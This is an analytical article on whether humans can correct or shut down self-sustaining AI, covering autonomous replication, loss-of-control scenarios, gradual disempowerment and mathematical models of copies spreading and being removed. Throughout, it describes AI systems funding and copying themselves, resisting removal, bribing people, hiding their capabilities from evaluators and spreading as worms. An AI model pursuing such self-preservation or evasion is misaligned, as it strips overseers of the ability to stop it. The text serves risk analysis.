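# Self-sustaining AI and the limits of human correction

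## What it means for an AI system to depend on people

Like any other computer program, an AI system needs people to own the machines it runs on, generate its electricity and pay its bills. If those people withdraw what they supply, the system stops. A self-sustaining AI system would instead pay its own running costs, find its own machines and restart itself after a shutdown, without anyone's consent. Interest in such systems comes from the argument that people can limit the damage an AI system does as long as it depends on them, because they can cut off what it needs. Once it supplied itself, they would lose that option, and the damage could keep growing long after everyone agreed that it should stop.

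Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, regard fully self-sustaining AI systems as a near-term possibility, but they acknowledge that none exists yet and that today's systems typically run on resources a human operator provides. The strength of the claim about harm depends on what those resources are and who can withhold them.

### What a running model needs

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. The file does nothing until someone loads it into the memory of suitable processors and runs it, so the model also needs compute, meaning processors, memory and time on them. The processors need electricity, and the model needs a network connection to reach anything outside its own machine. Somebody has to pay for all this and repair or replace the hardware as it wears out.

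Whoever holds the weights can run the model, and for the strongest models that normally means the developer and its hosting partners. Customers send requests to the developer's service, and the developer can refuse them. With open-weight models, however, anyone may download the weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on these models, warns that nobody can contain them after release and that users can retrain them to get around built-in safeguards. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts open-weight models about four months behind the best closed models for the period since January 2026, a gap comparable to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. People have therefore already given up much of their power to withdraw weights, and an AI system could obtain those of a capable model without stealing them.

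Compute is much more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They do not use all of it themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google, for example, divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, other internal uses and outside cloud customers. The five companies could therefore refuse service to a large share of the people and programs that rent AI hardware, if they knew which ones to refuse. But the remaining 29% is far more hardware than one copy of a model needs, and Epoch AI's data do not cover every owner.

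An AI system depends on utilities for electricity, telecoms companies to carry its traffic and technicians to replace failed parts. Losing some of these would affect it sooner than losing others. A server stops when its power fails, but it may run until the end of a billing period after payments stop, and perhaps for years without repair. Withholding maintenance is therefore a poor way to stop a system that is already doing damage.

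An AI agent can be inexpensive to run. Qu and colleagues divide the cost into model calls, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite the developer MiniMax's figure of roughly one dollar an hour to run its M2.5 model in some configurations. Running it continuously at that rate would cost about $8,800 a year, which a single hobbyist could afford.

A bare model can't do anything about these needs because it only produces output, but an agent might. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that pursue goals, often set by a user in ordinary language, with tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The code that connects the model to its tools is called scaffolding. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues describe the basic loop in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. A program sends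 the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes its next action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and chooses again. Such an agent stops if either the program or the access to the model is lost.

### Self-sustaining and self-sufficient

The word "autonomous" doesn't specify what an agent is independent of. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines cryptocurrency with AI, distinguishes an agent's ability to decide for itself from its ability to keep running. The survey observes that modern agents already decide a great deal, but an administrator can still shut down the servers they run on. A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent pay for things without a person approving each transaction, but it doesn't stop the operator from shutting the agent down.

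An agent that did escape its operator's off switch might be self-sustaining in the sense that it could buy what it needed in the human economy, as any customer does. Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, is a partial example. Its agents hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to fund their running costs, and breed successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a piece of speculative design based on Spore.fun, argues that such an agent cannot die and can only go bankrupt. It freezes when its wallet cannot cover the next transaction, and anyone can revive it by topping up the wallet. But it still depends on people to run the blockchain, the shared ledger on which it operates. Its income is also precarious. Qu and colleagues find that most projects of this type depend on a single source of money, typically the sale of newly minted joke currencies,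 and that a change in a platform's rules can make them fail.

Ajeya Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI population" early in 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence". An AI population is self-sufficient if the AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. AI systems might be able to run every part of the industry that produces them while human crews still maintain the power stations. If the crews died, the systems would have to build and deploy robots before the grid failed, and they might not manage it. Reaching Cotra's milestone therefore depends on what work people have handed over as well as on what the systems can do.

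Self-sustaining and self-sufficient systems differ greatly in how people can correct them, where correction means any human action that stops a system, removes its copies or changes its behaviour. A self-sustaining agent no longer depends on any particular person, but it still depends on people in general. They can cut it off if enough of them act together, perhaps across several countries and against a customer they may not recognise as a machine. Hu and Fangting give a small precedent from 2016, when stopping The DAO, a program on a blockchain, required a disputed change to the rules of the entire network. People would have no supplies to withdraw from a self-sufficient population, so they would have to attack the machines directly. The claim that nobody can cut off a system that supplies itself is therefore strictly true only of self-sufficient systems. For self-sustaining ones, it means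 that cutting them off would be difficult and require coordination.

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels, which can be read as a list of who is still able to pull the plug.

| Level | What the agent can do | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools over many steps, on a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor, by ending the process or revoking credentials |
| 2 | Earn at least what it spends | The company hosting it, whatever the agent's balance |
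| 3 | Set up copies of itself on new hosts faster than people take them down | Several hosts acting together |
| 4 | Also revise its own strategies and code when conditions change | Several hosts, against an agent that adapts to their countermeasures |

This scheme doesn't require an agent to make a chip or repair a power line, so an agent at level 4 would count as fully self-sustaining while still being far from Cotra's milestone.

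### The origin of autonomous replication and adaptation

Researchers had begun to test for the ingredients of self-sustenance by July 2023. Kinniment and colleagues belonged to the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, ARC Evals for short, which is now METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models. Their report introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

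- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The list covers money, compute and the handling of weights. It leaves out electricity, networks and repair, so it describes a self-sustaining system and takes the human economy for granted. (The agents in the 2023 tests completed only the easiest of twelve tasks.)

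Kinniment and colleagues also deliberately left stealing the weights off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be informative after a leak or a theft, when the system might have ready access to its weights. Later writers have not always followed them. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, divide autonomous replication into exfiltration, where a model copies its own weights to an outside server, and adaptation to the new environment. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that Anthropic's version gives more weight to offensive skills such as exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving people. A model could fail a test of stealing weights and still meet the 2023 definition, and stealing the weights of an open-weight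 model would be pointless because they are already public.

Kinniment and colleagues were also early to connect replication with the most harm a model could do. An evaluator normally asks what a model could do with given tools in a given time. If the model can spread copies outside human control, the evaluator has to ask what it might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. Those copies could spend money on making more copies, fine-tune themselves and possibly train more capable successors. Crude methods such as ransomware or blackmail could do serious harm at that scale. This argument concerns what an evaluator can rule out, and does not show whether the copies would in fact multiply.

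ARA is an ability that a model might have and never use. METR's 2024 work on rogue replication deals with models that use it outside human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, describes a system that funds itself, acquires computing resources, maintains copies on new machines and adapts to security measures. The paper contrasts this with other dangerous capabilities, which make existing risks worse but do not by themselves take a system beyond human oversight. An Australian government framework, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), gives its own definition, in which one or a few agents become able to copy themselves, secure compute and evade shutdown, creating a self-sustaining population that outlives the task the original was deployed for.

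A rogue deployment can still depend on people. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses the phrase for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. Such agents could run entirely on the company's own servers and electricity, so the company could presumably switch them off once somebody found them.

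### Grades of loss of control

Policy documents group these dangers under "loss of control", but they disagree about what the term means. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a database might already fit that description. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that systems be outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to clarify the term by looking at the outcomes that writers describe. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage.

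They place scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which requires both preventing the AI system from taking further harmful actions and halting the process it has already set off. Repairing the damage afterwards does not count as interruption. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall without standing the fallen ones back up.

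Three grades come out of this. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, potentially at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and the example throughout is human extinction. Stix and colleagues draw the line between Deviation and Bounded at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from an American assessment of national risks. Their scale is logarithmic, with

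score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

so that $1 scores 0, the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62 and a loss of $550 trillion, which stands for extinction, scores 100. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in the Bounded grade and four in the Strict one. Uuk and colleagues, in summarising the scheme, give Bounded loss of control "low persistence". That is hard to square with the original, where containment is difficult and may be very expensive.

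Being self-sustaining is not enough to put a system in the Strict grade. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues classify, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal while hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. They grade this as Bounded because people eventually take the systems offline. An agent that paid its own bills and moved from host to host could cause a long and damaging emergency of the same grade. To reach the Strict grade, it would have to bring about something like extinction, which requires far more than the ability to pay for servers.

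The scheme is less useful for a system that is hard to remove but does little harm, such as a population of agents that funds itself by sending spam. Under the scheme's definitions, this system would score high on persistence and low on severity. But Stix and colleagues found it too difficult to estimate the cost of persistence separately, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes. Every scenario in their graph therefore has equal scores on the two, which leaves no obvious place for a persistent system that does little harm. They also leave human disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain, which excludes the case where people survive but can no longer correct the systems around them.

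## Why dependence might keep harm bounded, and where the reasoning fails

A system that is hard to remove may do little damage, and a system that anyone could switch off may do a great deal. Getting from "it depends on people" to "its harm has a ceiling" therefore takes an argument, which has five premises:

1. The system needs inputs, such as compute, electricity, a network connection and money, and it stops without them.
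2. People control those inputs.
3. People will notice that the system is doing harm.
4. They will cut the inputs in time.
5. Once the system stops, the harm stops too.

If all five are true, the harm is bounded. The first is plainly true of AI systems running in 2026, and the second is mostly true. The other three are predictions about how people will behave and what kind of harm will occur.

### What each premise limits

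Let h(t) be the harm a system does per day at time t, T the time at which people correct it, and L the harm that continues after that. The total is

H = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt + L,

or simply hT + L if the rate is constant. A system that does $1 million of damage a day for a year before anyone stops it, and leaves nothing behind, has done $365 million of damage.

T is made up of the time people take to notice the harm, to agree on a response and to carry it out. Premise 3 limits the first of these and premise 4 limits the other two. Premises 1 and 2 make it possible to stop the system by cutting its inputs at all. Premise 5 amounts to setting L at zero. None of the five limits h, so the argument allows a system to do any amount of damage on its first day. (If a system multiplies, h also rises over time, and a delay at the end costs far more than the same delay at the beginning.)

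Persistence, as Stix and colleagues define it, has two parts: the difficulty of stopping the system itself, which affects T in this formula, and the difficulty of halting what it has set off, which affects L.

### Dependence as a reason for restraint

Dependence might also hold down h by giving the system a motive to limit the damage it does. AI Impacts points out that an advanced AI system that killed all humans before it could run its own supply chain would be taking a risk. That risk matters only to a system that has to survive to pursue its long-term goals. A system without such goals would have less reason to gather power, but it would also have no reason to protect the people who keep it running. The motive also wouldn't restrain a system that does harm through a malfunction.

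Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out a version of this idea as a bargaining model. People and an AI system divide one unit of resources. The AI system has a goal of its own and places no value on people. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could still produce without them. Human cooperation is therefore worth a fraction 1 − θ of its output, and it will give up at most that share of the resources to get it. Let x be the share people need, both to keep their labour and infrastructure going and to be as well off as they were before AI. A deal that benefits both sides exists only if

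θ < 1 − x.

Suppose people need 40% of the resources. An AI system that could produce 70% of its output without people would offer them at most 30%, so no deal could meet their needs. Greater capability wouldn't change this, because it raises what the system gains from cooperation and what it could do alone in the same proportion.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. In Mohseni's model, an AI system with enough bargaining power pays people only what it takes to keep them working, or what they would have had if bargaining failed. Both amounts can be less than people had before AI, even if the system depends on them completely. Slaveholders similarly depended on the work of the people they enslaved while giving them little in return.

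The model also bears on premise 2, which treats "people" as one party. If an AI system can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut each other, and each ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. Only a group that controls something the system can't get elsewhere has leverage. The same holds for switching a system off. Fifty hosting companies that can each refuse a customer have less power to do it than one company that is the only host. In an example Mohseni computes, a small group controlling such a chokepoint stays better off than before AI until the system is almost independent, while everyone else starts needing the system to care about them much earlier.

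These results follow from a simple model, and Mohseni assumes rather than proves that independence grows with capability. Researchers also disagree about how fast it might grow. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI systems are nearly imminent, while Lee thinks they might never arrive.

### Harm that is too fast or lasts too long

Cutting off a system's inputs cannot undo harm it has already done. Stix and colleagues cite a small example in which a user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, only to find the cheapest eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31 without asking. OpenAI could have shut Operator down at any moment, but doing so after the purchase would not have got the money back.

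One of their twelve scenarios has the same structure on a global scale. An AI system releases biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours. A system that still needed human crews to run its power stations could carry out this attack if it placed no value on its own future. Its servers might fail a few weeks later, but only after most people had died.

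Other harms continue after the system that started them is shut down. In another scenario, an AI system releases a contagious and lethal virus, and people need months or years to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine. Friendly AI systems might find a candidate vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and industrial production would still take time. Unplugging the hostile system on the first day would prevent it from releasing a second virus but would not stop the first from spreading.

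Damage to institutions can also outlast its cause. In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed a scenario in which many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, wear down political and economic systems until society collapses irreversibly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the scenario for leaving out the ways people would resist. But if such a collapse happened, switching off the AI systems that contributed to it would not rebuild a court system or a currency.

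Correction can itself add to L. The Apollo list includes a "production web", a network of automated companies that people eventually need to stop by physical means. In the best case they succeed, but decades of economic dislocation follow, possibly with famine. The people deciding whether to act would know this, which gives them a reason to wait.

### Harm that people do not notice

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two ways people might fail to notice a dangerous system. They might not see how powerful it is becoming until too late, or they might know how powerful it is but not realise that it is heading towards a harmful result, and so have no reason to turn it off. The essay treats speed and poor detection as parts of the same problem. Astronomers who spot a meteorite years in advance can respond slowly, while someone with little warning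 of a flash flood may survive by moving quickly.

People can miss harm that no one is deliberately hiding. In one Apollo scenario, an AI email assistant gradually makes a large part of the population anxious about writing to each other and quick to take offence. It takes years for everyone to notice the pattern. The developers had measured how much people used the product but never asked how they felt about their email.

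A capable system might also have a reason to hide. Mohseni considers an AI system that people would halt if they knew how capable it was. Let V be the value to the system of continuing, and η the probability that an evaluation exposes its attempt to hide. Hiding is worthwhile if it costs the system less than

(1 − η)V.

If highly capable systems are also fairly uncommon, then in every pure-strategy equilibrium of the model they all hide their abilities, including those that are well disposed towards people. People then learn nothing about capability from the evaluation, and evidence that a system has hidden its abilities does not show that it is hostile. Mohseni recommends that people not decide to halt a system based on capability alone. The result undermines premise 3, because people's readiness to act on what they find makes it harder to find.

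### People who keep a harmful system running

Premise 4 assumes that the people who could stop the system want to, but some of them may be working for it. In one of the Apollo scenarios, an AI system steals billions of dollars and uses the money to bribe people to approve its software changes. Anyone who tries to stop it finds their bank account empty and faces harassment online. In another, a system manipulates terrorist groups and helps them make biological weapons, which they release across the world. Both systems still depend on people, but those people don't intend to withdraw their help. Accomplices can also do physical work that an AI system can't, so a system may become dangerous well before it has robots.

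Most people who keep a harmful system running would probably have more ordinary reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies that hand decisions to AI because competitors who do so are faster, and armed forces that cannot give up automated weapons without being outmatched. With each step, turning the systems off would do more damage, because livelihoods and national defence depend on them more, even if no one chose this outcome. A government that compares the harm from the systems with the damage from a shutdown will tolerate whichever seems smaller, so the amount of harm it will accept from the systems keeps growing.

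People can keep full physical control over a system's inputs and still be unable to use that control without losses they are unwilling to accept. People and the system then depend on each other, and the side that can better endure a break has the advantage.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and co-authors made the best-known argument of this kind in 2025, calling it "gradual disempowerment". They observe that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thinking. AI could outcompete people in almost all of these roles. Workers would lose their wages and their part in economic decisions. States would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer needed. AI systems would produce much of the culture, which could then spread without keeping people productive or even alive. Each of these losses would make the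 others worse, until people had no effective way to reverse them.

On this argument, people could own every chip and staff every power station and still lose control of what the machines are used for. This could happen without AI systems coordinating, seizing power or sustaining themselves.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, gives the main sceptical reply, which is that people who lose their wages can still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. The notes acknowledge that this could leave wealth and power in very few hands. But they express doubt that the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power too, if their AI systems were aligned, meaning that the systems reliably served their interests.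 These people could get truthful warnings from their own AI systems, and they would be few enough to coordinate. The notes include an explicit guess that the chance of all humans losing power despite solved alignment is roughly a tenth of the chance of extreme power concentration or of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument respond that property and taxation both rely on a state to enforce them, so they offer little protection if the state stops serving people. They also doubt that formal authority guarantees real power. The British tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends it. An obvious objection to this comparison is that English kings lost much of their power through rebellion and civil war, so they noticed they were losing it.

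Jedlička objects more generally that the scenarios of Kulveit and Kasirzadeh contain feedback that worsens the risks but none that slows them, and that they depict societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, possibly long before the most advanced systems arrive, and uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people bring about because they expect such systems. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring as a defence of premise 4, because people who resist AI can lose, and a conflict over AI can push governments to rely on it more.

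The sceptical notes also argue that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. It is unclear how much time there would be. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi warns that "gradual", like "slow takeoff", is a relative term, here meaning slower than the standard scenarios of sudden takeover. Time may not help if people lose interest in using it. The same notes describe a world with about 20 leading AI companies in which people come to believe whatever justifies the systems they already use. They choose AI products that play down long-term risks and dismiss studies showing that these products mislead them. A minority invests carefully and prefers truthful AI, but this minority controls less and less.

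*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as disempowered only if they permanently lose both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic means of restoring it, so dependence and temporary delegation are not sufficient. But premise 4 can fail long before that point, because it fails whenever the people who control the inputs would rather leave the system running. The concentration of power that sceptics consider more likely could easily produce that situation, since a few owners might do very well out of a system that harmed everyone else.

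### Independence without harm

An AI that sustains itself won't necessarily do great harm. An agent might rent one small server, pay for it by selling translations, and hide so well that nobody ever removes it. If errors in those translations did $1,000 of damage a day, the total would have no upper limit, because T is infinite, but it would take about 3,800 years to reach the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues set for Bounded loss of control. They also class the released virus as Bounded, and their estimate for it assumes that it kills 25% to 35% of the world's population.

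Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett's 2024 argument that independence could make AI safer, because a system that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing when cooperation ends if the system can get everything it wants without taking anything from them. But they lose out if it wants resources they have. Even without a war, a system that could outbid people for land, energy and materials would leave them with less of all three.

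Whether a system would want those resources depends on its goals. Mohseni's more pessimistic results assume insatiable goals, for which more resources are always useful, and Mohseni grants that this assumption could be false. A system with a modest goal might stop acquiring resources once it had achieved that goal, but it would no longer have a practical reason to keep people well off. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Farmers had stopped needing the animals, which still depended on them for food, and that was enough to cause the decline without any hostility.

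Independence therefore removes one limit on harm, but the harm itself has to come from a goal that conflicts with what people need, a malfunction, or instructions from someone who wants to do damage. The system also needs enough power to do significant harm.

### Twelve scenarios, sorted by what makes them harmful

Stix and colleagues plotted scenarios that can serve as a rough check on how much of the feared harm depends on time. They grouped these scenarios by outcome, such as pandemics or infrastructure failure. The table instead groups them by the part of the formula that seems to account for most of each scenario's harm, based on the outcomes that Stix and colleagues quote.

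| Scenario | Estimated loss | Main source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden infection, then most people die within hours | $543.5 trillion | h: the damage is almost immediate |
| Humanity dies out before it can organise a defence | $543.5 trillion | h: the damage outpaces any response |
| Extinction as a form of disempowerment (two scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Unclear: the outcomes give no time course |
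| Lethal virus, with a vaccine months or years away | $120 trillion | L, and T if the system releases more viruses |
| Terrorist groups release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | L: the outbreaks continue |
| Production web that people struggle to stop | $16.7 trillion | T, then L from the shutdown |
| Security system locks out administrators | $13.3 trillion | T: it resists removal |
| Automated clashes between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | h at first, then T as fighting spreads |
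| Power-grid systems cause blackouts | $2.26 trillion | T: they block human intervention |
| Email assistant makes people anxious | $6.32 billion a year | T: people take years to notice |
| Theft, bribery and harassment | $3 billion | T: accomplices protect the system |

In all eight non-extinction scenarios, the harm comes at least partly from persistence, through T or L. Severity alone is enough in two of the four extinction scenarios, and possibly in all four. Faster correction would help most in the five scenarios where T accounts for much of the harm from the start, none of which has an estimated loss above $16.7 trillion. It would help much less against a virus that is already spreading, and not at all against an attack that kills most people within hours. On this reading, dependence offers the least protection against the worst outcomes, unless it deters a system from causing them.

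The plot can't confirm this pattern, because its two axes share one dollar figure. Stix and colleagues consider severity and persistence roughly equivalent for these scenarios. Several of the estimates cover only a short part of the harm. The production web causes decades of dislocation, but its estimate is based on the fall in world output during the first three years of the Great Depression. The blackout estimate covers three months, and the email assistant estimate covers one year of US medical costs. These assumptions, which Stix and colleagues describe as conservative, lower the estimates for the scenarios in which duration matters most.

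The figure for extinction is the average of two rough estimates, one that values each life at $50,000 and one that adds up the world's wealth. Because the scale is logarithmic, large differences in loss become small differences in score. The theft scenario scores about 64 and the lethal virus about 96, although the estimated loss from the virus is 40,000 times as large.

The selection is also uneven. Stix and colleagues left out every scenario they could not price, but extinction was easy to price, and they acknowledge that this difference may distort the picture. They don't estimate how likely any scenario is. The twelve scenarios are worries that writers have described in enough detail to price, so counting them can't show which kind of harm to expect.

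The claim about dependence holds only in a narrower form. Dependence limits how long an AI system can keep doing harm, but only if the people who can cut off its inputs are willing to do so in time. If the system became self-sustaining, that limit would weaken, but the damage it could do in a day and the damage it could leave behind would depend on other things.

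## When a population of AI copies grows and when it dies out

If an AI system copies itself, the damage it does each day can grow even if no single copy becomes more dangerous. People then have to remove copies faster than new ones appear, and the simplest model includes only these two rates.

### Copying and removal

Suppose each copy sets up new ones at an average rate of b per day, and people remove each copy at a rate of d per day, so that a copy lasts 1/d days on average. A population that starts with N₀ copies will have, on average,

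N(t) = N₀e^((b−d)t)

copies after t days. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that one copy produces before someone removes it. In this model R = b/d, and the population tends to grow if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. A growing population doubles every ln 2/(b − d) days, where ln 2 is about 0.693.

For example, if copies double every four days when nobody removes any, b is 0.693/4, or about 0.173 per day. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, at Anthropic) also suggests a doubling time of days, for small models on household devices. If people take seven days on average to remove a copy, R is 1.21 and the population doubles about every 23 days. If they take five days, R is 0.87 and the population halves about every 26 days. The break-even removal time is 1/b, or about 5.8 days, which is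 how long a copy needs on average to produce one replacement.

The mean removal time has to stay below 5.8 days, and a few long-lived copies can raise it a lot. If people removed nine copies in ten after one day but took 60 days to find the tenth, the mean would be 6.9 days and the population would grow. The growth rate also depends on how removal times vary. The formula assumes that a copy is as likely to be found on its first day as on its hundredth. If every copy instead lasted exactly seven days, R would still be 1.21, but the population would double about every 12 days.

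### What growth does to harm

If the translation agent that did $1,000 of damage a day also doubled every four days, and nobody removed any copies, it would reach the $1.4 billion threshold for Bounded loss of control in about 72 days instead of thousands of years. When the harm per day grows with the population, the total by time T is

H = h₀(e^((b−d)T) − 1)/(b − d) + L,

where h₀ is the harm per day at the start and L, as before, is the harm that continues after people have stopped the system. With h₀ at $1,000, no removal and L at zero, the total is about $1 million after 30 days and $34 billion after 90. Half of the $34 billion comes in the last four days. People who shut down every copy on day 90 would have kept the harm bounded, but the bound would be very high.

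The table applies the formula to different removal times, starting from one copy.

| Average time to removal | R | Trend | Average copies on day 90 | Average harm by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No limit | Doubles every 4 days | 5.9 million | $34 billion |
| 14 days | 2.43 | Doubles every 7 days | 9,600 | $94 million |
| 7 days | 1.21 | Doubles every 23 days | 15 | $475,000 |
| 5.8 days | 1 | Steady | 1 | $90,000 |
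| 5 days | 0.87 | Halves every 26 days | 0.09 | $34,000 |

Removing copies too slowly to stop the growth can still prevent almost all of the damage for a while. Taking seven days to remove each copy leaves R above 1, but it cuts the total harm over 90 days by a factor of about 70,000 and gives people time to find a better response. Once R is below 1, the total harm stays limited even if nobody ever organises a final shutdown. With five-day removal, it averages about $37,000 over all time.

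### Chance

These figures are averages, and a population that starts with one copy may well end with it. Let x be the probability that a copy's line, meaning the copy and all its descendants, eventually dies out. Either people remove the copy before it reproduces, which has probability d/(b + d), or it produces a second copy first, and then both lines have to die out. So

x = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]x².

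The solutions are x = 1 and x = d/b. If R is above 1, the second applies, and the line dies out with probability 1/R, which is about 82% with seven-day removal. The average of 15 copies on day 90 therefore comes from a large majority of cases with no copies left and a minority with about 80 each. If ten copies start independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 14%.

An escape that dies out is therefore weak evidence that the next one will too. In this example, most single escapes fail even though R is above 1. *AgentWorm* (2026), which models malicious instructions passing between 40,000 copies of the agent program OpenClaw, states that any R above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak. That is true of its equations, which treat the infected population as a continuous quantity and leave out chance. Leaving out chance makes little difference at that model's R values of 21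 to 32, but the claim would be badly wrong at an R of 1.2.

Lines die out more often if reproduction is uneven. Suppose only one copy in four could reproduce, but did so four times as fast. R would be unchanged, but a single copy's line would die out about 96% of the time. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which measures how attacks spread from one AI agent's memory to another's, reports that a few agents do most of the spreading.

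When R is below 1, every line eventually dies out, but the population may persist if new copies keep escaping. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, gives the example of a coding agent that has permission to copy itself for large tasks, where a small fraction of the copies start spawning outside the authorised environment. Monitoring removes these fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, but more keep arriving. If F copies escape per day, the unauthorised population settles at F/(d − b). With the five-day removal from the earlier example, one escape a day would sustain about 37 copies indefinitely. If the authorised population grows exponentially, the unauthorised one grows at the same rate. Cadotte shows that the unauthorised population's total burden over all time is finite only if the total number of escapes is finite, so a developer can't rely on fast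 removal alone.

### Copies that pay for their machines

An agent that rents its machines can add copies only as fast as it can afford them. If each copy has a daily surplus s after paying its own running costs, setting up another copy costs c, and the agent reinvests everything, then

b = s/c and R = s/(cd).

R is what a copy saves over its lifetime divided by the price of a replacement. Suppose a copy costs $24 a day to run and earns $34, and a new one costs $100 to set up. Each copy then saves $10 a day, so b is 0.1. The population doubles about every seven days if no copies are removed, and a copy must survive ten days on average to replace itself.

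Growth of this kind is sensitive to income because only a small part of income is surplus. A 15% fall in earnings would roughly halve b, and a 30% fall would stop the copying altogether. The projects that Qu and colleagues describe could easily see a fall of that size, since most depend on a single source of money. A one-off theft of $1 million would pay for 10,000 copies at once, but it would raise N₀ without raising b, and those copies would still dwindle if R stayed below 1.

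In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues report building an experimental worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. The worm runs an open-weight model on the computers it breaks into. Each new infection costs the attacker nothing, so b depends on how quickly the worm can find and break into machines, not on the price of machines.

### What ends exponential growth

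The 90-day example without removal ends with 5.9 million copies, and every one of them needs somewhere to run. Researchers who model ordinary worms have long had to deal with this limit. The classic equation is

di/dt = βi(1 − i),

where i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected and β is its initial growth rate. Growth is nearly exponential at first, then slows as more of the machines the worm reaches already have it. For a worm that tries addresses at random, *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) gives β as rV/A, where r is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per unit of time, V the number of vulnerable machines and A the number of addresses. Fixing vulnerable machines therefore slows the worm as well as lowering its ceiling.

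The Code Red worm of 2001 fits this quite well. *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* (Staniford, 2001) estimated that each infected machine infected about 1.8 others per hour in the July outbreak and about 0.7 on 1 August, when the worm soon ran out of new machines. At these rates, the number of infected machines would double in about 23 minutes and one hour respectively. Staniford inferred that a little less than half as many machines were vulnerable the second time, as the formula for β would suggest. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver) then used a model derived from Code Red's spread to analyse the threat from worms in general.

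A larger supply of machines prolongs a population's growth only slightly. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* proves that the time a worm takes to spread widely rises only with the logarithm of the size of the network. If the population doubles every four days, ten times as many machines would add about 13 days of growth.

Removing copies lowers the level where the population settles. If a machine can be infected again after people remove a copy from it, the share of machines with a copy levels off at 1 − 1/R. *AgentWorm* uses a formula of this type, and its values of R imply that 95% to 97% of the agents would be infected at any given time. In the worked example with seven-day removal, the share would be about 18%. It would fall further if people also fixed the weakness that let the copy in.

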